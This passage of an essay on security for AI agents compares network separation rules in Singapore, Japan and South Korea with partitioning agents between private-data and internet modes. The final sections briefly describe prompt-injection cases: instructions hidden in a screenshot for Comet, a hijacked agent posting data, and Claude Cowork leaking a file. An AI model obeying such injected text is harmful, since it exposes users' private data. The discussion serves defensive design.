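Finally, the software should log every transfer on the private side, with the time, the sender and a copy of the data. If an agent later behaves strangely, someone can trace the problem to a particular file, which the Pentagon's investigators could not do with thousands of thumb drives.

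## Government and bank networks split from the internet

Air gaps mostly protect specialised equipment and secret files. Between 2013 and 2018, South Korea, Japan and Singapore imposed similar separations on bank staff, town clerks and nurses, who needed the internet for ordinary work and were used to doing everything on one computer. These office networks are the closest human precedent for an agent partition. All three countries have since loosened their rules.

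### Singapore's second device

In June 2016, The Straits Times reported that 100,000 public service computers would lose internet access from May 2017. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong defended the plan by warning that people might otherwise find their addresses and tax returns for sale online. Lee had been using separate computers since the start of the year and described this as "inconvenient but it's doable", according to *PM Lee Hsien Loong* (2016).

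Officials could request a second device for browsing. GovInsider's *No, internet isn't blocked, says Singapore Government* reported that this device could not reach the email system or citizens' data. The work computer therefore resembled private-data mode, and the second device resembled internet mode. Email weakened the separation because outside messages still reached the work computer.

About a year after the change, Rice Media's *What is Life at Work Without the Internet?* interviewed civil servants, whose names it changed. One worked in a department where 20 people shared two internet terminals, and had to walk to a terminal several times a day to download attachments. Another emailed spreadsheet formulas from the internet device to the work computer, and often gave up and used a personal phone. Most offices issued tablets or second laptops, but staff still had to move everything between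 devices. If each of those 20 people made three five-minute trips a day, the department would lose five hours a day, or about 3 percent of its working time.

The few interviewees were mostly annoyed, though one who handled very sensitive data thought the inconvenience was worth it. GovTech, the government's technology agency, agrees that the rule hindered productivity. GovTech's *Secure Internet Surfing* calls separation a "last-resort measure" from a time when no mature product could protect government data.

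After about three and a half years of using a second device to browse the internet, most of Singapore's 146,000 public servants could browse on their work laptops from 2 November 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Most S'pore public servants will have secure Internet access* (2020). The new system, Secure Internet Surfing, loads each web page in an isolated container away from the laptop and filters out malware. Staff can open links from their email and post text on social media. When they download files, the system isolates possible malware and passes on only clean content. They still have to request access to particular sites.

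### The SingHealth breach

Singapore's public hospitals were not part of the original separation. IHiS, the agency that ran their computer systems, had considered separating them but chose a remote browser instead because hospitals said staff needed the internet for daily work, according to Mothership's *SingHealth cyber attack COI* (2018). A trial of the browser was due to finish in September 2018.

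Attackers broke into SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public hospitals and clinics, before its network was split from the internet. According to Ee's *Prevention Is No Cure*, a case study based on the official inquiry, they infected a workstation in August 2017, probably through a phishing email, and spent months taking over other computers and administrator accounts. Between 27 June and 4 July 2018 they copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients and the medication records of about 160,000. They specifically sought the prime minister's records.

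Within days of the announcement, Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean said that the government "could and should have" separated the hospitals from the internet too, and that this would have disrupted the attack (Teo, 2018, *Speech by Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean at the Public Service*). It probably would have, because although a phishing email could still have infected a workstation, the attackers would have found it much harder to control the malware or send 1.5 million records to servers abroad. The same difficulty arose with the worm agent.btz inside the Pentagon's networks.

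The five-month inquiry put more emphasis on ordinary failings. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019) summarises its findings that staff ignored clear signs of an attack and that IHiS could have fixed many of the technical weaknesses beforehand. The inquiry recommended an internet access strategy that minimises exposure to outside threats, but this did not commit the hospitals to permanent separation. Ee points out that the attackers needed almost a year to reach the records and that the defenders could have stopped them at several stages.

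The government also checked its other systems and found that the same attackers had not breached them. This is only weak evidence that separation works, because people looking for the prime minister's medical records had little reason to attack systems such as the tourism board's.

### Hospitals without the internet

The Ministry of Health cut SingHealth's computers off from the internet on 19 July 2018, after detecting more malicious activity. The other two public healthcare groups followed by 23 July. Hospitals had been using the internet for tasks including laboratory reports, referrals to private clinics, video consultations and insurance claims, the health minister said in the ministry's *Cyberattack on SingHealth's IT System* (2018). Engineers worked through the weekend to build substitutes.

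One problem involved suspected strokes, which must be diagnosed quickly. Some hospitals had no neurologists and consulted the National Neuroscience Institute by video over the internet, so they needed a dedicated line to replace that connection. Other problems were smaller but affected more people. The ministry's chief data adviser, James Yip, told the inquiry that staff had to look up patients' insurance details and savings accounts on separate, shared devices, which made patients wait longer. The New Paper's *Internet separation has lengthened waiting times for patients* (2018) reports his warning that staff had begun using their own phones for work, which created new security risks. He considered the arrangement unsustainable.

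In August 2018, the minister said that the remaining problems affected efficiency but not patients' safety. By January 2019, the ministry acknowledged difficulties in emergency care and in checking prescriptions. The Ministry of Health's *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry* (2019) set out a plan with three levels of access:

- Staff who did not need the internet, such as some administrators, would not get it.
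- Most staff would keep using a separate device.
- A smaller group, such as doctors who have to compare an online drug reference with a patient's record urgently, would get a "virtual browser" on their work computers.

The minister compared the virtual browser to a decontamination room where someone opens a letter, photographs it and passes on only the photograph. The ministry planned to test it for six months with pharmacists, emergency doctors and a few other groups.

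By late 2021, IHiS had extended this exception, the virtual browser, to more than 75 percent of the 60,000 public healthcare staff and expected nearly all of them to have it by the end of the year, OpenGov Asia reported. The computers were still cut off from the internet except through the virtual browser and in some special wireless zones. NCS's *Securing healthcare patients' data & devices* (2024), a supplier's account, says that the product that later replaced the browser improved performance and user experience, which suggests that the browser was too slow or awkward for some uses.

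In June 2026, Newswav's *Singapore Builds Secure AI System for 150,000 Public Officers* reported that selected Singapore officials were testing AI Assistant Desk, a platform for personal AI assistants. GovTech wants the platform to have customisable rules, a set of approved tools and a registry of the agents in use. These controls would limit what an agent can do with its access, much as Secure Internet Surfing limits what a person can do with theirs.

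### Japan's three zones

Japan began with its local governments. In May 2015, a leak of personal data from the Japan Pension Service came to light, and by December the government had asked every municipality to divide its network into three zones. The Cabinet Office's outline of the policy, *「三層の対策」によるセキュリティ対策の強化について*, describes them:

- The first zone holds systems that use My Number, the national identity number, such as tax and social security. Its computers do not let staff copy data out.
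- The second connects to LGWAN, a closed network that links local governments, and holds personnel, accounting and document systems.
- The third connects to the internet, for web browsing, outside email and the municipality's website.

Files and messages could pass from the third zone to the second only after software had removed anything potentially harmful. The central government subsidized the work, and every municipality had finished by July 2017.

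In a May 2020 review, *自治体情報セキュリティ対策の見直しのポイント*, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications credits the zones with a large reduction in security incidents. This is the most direct claim of success from any of the three countries, but it comes from the ministry that ordered the change. Municipalities had also joined shared, closely monitored internet gateways run with their prefectures, and these gateways may have caused some of the reduction.

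The same review describes how staff lost time when they followed the approved procedures for loading data into the My Number systems and retrieving attachments from internet email. The ministry had other reasons to change course, as government policy now favoured cloud services, a new law was moving paperwork online, and more employees were working from home.

In December 2020, about three and a half years after the last municipality had finished, the ministry revised its guidelines to let each municipality choose where its staff did most of their work.

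| Model | Main work computers | Connection to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, the original | LGWAN zone | Through the internet zone, with files cleaned on the way in |
| Beta, from 2020 | Internet zone | Direct |
| Beta-prime, from 2020 | Internet zone, along with important systems such as accounting and document management | Direct |
| Alpha-prime, proposed in 2024 | LGWAN zone | As in alpha, plus direct links to chosen cloud services |

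None of these models puts the My Number systems on the internet side. Municipalities that choose beta replace some prevention with detection, and must also meet stricter conditions, which the ministry set out in *今後の地方公共団体の情報セキュリティ対策に係る検討事項について* (2023). They need software that watches each computer for signs of an intrusion, staff training, and an emergency response team.

Many municipalities wanted something in between, because staff in the LGWAN zone needed video meetings and other cloud services. The ministry proposed alpha-prime for them in *各検討項目の改定方針* (2024), with outside certification to establish that a cloud service is safe. Other municipalities wanted to move to beta-prime but told the ministry they did not know how. In March 2024 the ministry published a handbook for them, *地方公共団体向けβ'モデル移行に向けた手順書*, with examples from municipalities that had already moved.

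The ministry has since turned its attention from the layout of networks to whether municipalities carry out their security measures. An April 2026 working group report, *地方公共団体におけるサイバーセキュリティに関する支援策及び実効性確保の検討に係るワーキンググループ 報告書*, proposes more support from central government and the prefectures, a detailed list of the measures that an amended law requires, and checks on progress.

### South Korea's banks and ministries

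South Korea kept its rule for longer. Since September 2013, financial firms have had to keep their internal systems apart from the internet, and the rule required physical separation, according to Daum's *Network separation rules for financial firms set for easing to facilitate AI*. Chambers' *FSC Unveils Network Separation Improvement Roadmap* (2024), a legal summary, calls the policy effective at protecting customers' information, but also reports growing criticism of the rule as outdated and peculiar to South Korea. The claim of effectiveness is a lawyer's assessment, not a measurement, and it is hard to say how many thefts the separation prevented.

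Critics said the separation made work inefficient and kept firms from developing new products (The Korea Times, 2024). Generative AI made this worse, because most of the leading models run on their suppliers' servers. A bank whose internal network has no outside connection cannot use such a model on its own data. An agent in private-data mode usually also depends on a model that runs on its supplier's servers.

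The regulator, the Financial Services Commission, loosened the rule through a series of exceptions. In 2022 it planned to exempt development and testing servers, as long as they used pseudonymised data (The Asia Business Daily, *Financial Services Commission Allows Reuse of Pseudonymized Financial Data*). After consulting firms and security experts, it announced a broader plan on 13 August 2024 in *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry*. Firms could apply to use generative AI and more cloud software in a regulatory sandbox, which suspends a rule for approved services under extra conditions. In the longer term, the commission wants a law that lets firms choose their own security measures and holds them responsible for the results, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Increased Use of Generative AI in Financial Sector*.

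In January 2026 the commission published draft amendments that would allow SaaS, software that runs on a supplier's servers and that customers use over the internet (Chambers' *Fintech 2026*). On 22 May it announced that firms could use AI and SaaS for security work. The press linked this decision to Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. The commission decided that banks needed AI to defend themselves, although a more dangerous internet could also have been a reason to keep the networks apart.

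The commission opened the networks in stages. The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Authorities Permit Use of AI and SaaS for Security Purposes* describes three rounds of applications, with up to 10 institutions in June and July, 10 to 20 more in August and September, and the rest in the last quarter of the year. The commission was also considering lifting the rule entirely for firms with outstanding security and AI skills.

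These exceptions have accumulated much as connectors do on a personal agent, but somebody reviewed each exception, and a firm had to show that it could manage the risk before getting access.

South Korea's government agencies also had to separate their networks. The National Network Security Framework replaces their uniform split with three grades of data: classified, sensitive and open. An agency can then apply strict controls to classified data and let staff use open data on the internet or with an outside AI service. This is closer to information-flow control than to a partition, and like information-flow control it depends on correct labels. A document graded too low loses its protection, whereas under a uniform split a clerk can misjudge a document's sensitivity without harm as long as it stays on the internal network.

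### Success at a price, then finer control

The three countries gave lost time, cloud services and, later, AI as their reasons for loosening the rules. None did so because attackers had broken through the separation. The evidence on security is thin but mostly favourable. Japan had fewer incidents, and separation would plausibly have hampered the SingHealth attackers. The drawbacks are better documented, although nobody reliably quantified them. Separation seems to have worked, but governments accepted its drawbacks only until they had an alternative. The Korean rule lasted longest, perhaps because individual firms could not opt out of it.

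The alternatives kept much of the separation. Japan's My Number systems stay in their own zone, and Singapore's hospital computers still had no direct internet connection in 2021. The alternatives relaxed the rules for everyday work, where strict separation was most burdensome and protected the least sensitive data. The hospitals also show how quickly a rule can become unworkable when people need both networks at once, since staff there were using their own phones within four months.

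Several of these alternatives are less suited to AI agents because they depend on the user being human. A remote browser protects a doctor because malicious code stays on the server and only a picture of the page reaches the work computer. The doctor can read a hostile sentence in that picture without obeying it, but an AI agent may obey it, as Brave's researchers showed when they hid instructions for Comet in a screenshot. Cleaning a downloaded file has the same limitation because it removes malicious code but leaves the text, which may contain a prompt injection.

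The outbound connection is also less secure when an agent uses it. Secure Internet Surfing lets an official post on a social media site, and the government trusts that person not to post a citizen's tax return. A hijacked agent with the same browser could post one in seconds. Alpha-prime's certified cloud services would not solve this either. Claude Cowork's own supplier ran a service as trustworthy as any certified one, but Claude Cowork still leaked a file through it because the attacker also had an account there.

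Japan's beta model transfers better to AI agents, because software that monitors for intrusions can also monitor an agent. But the software has to detect a theft before the data is gone, and an agent can send a file much faster than an emergency team can respond. South Korea's agencies now grade data by sensitivity, and those grades apply whether a person or an agent reads the data. The grades could also determine when Meta's one-way switch cuts off an agent's internet access, provided the data is graded correctly.
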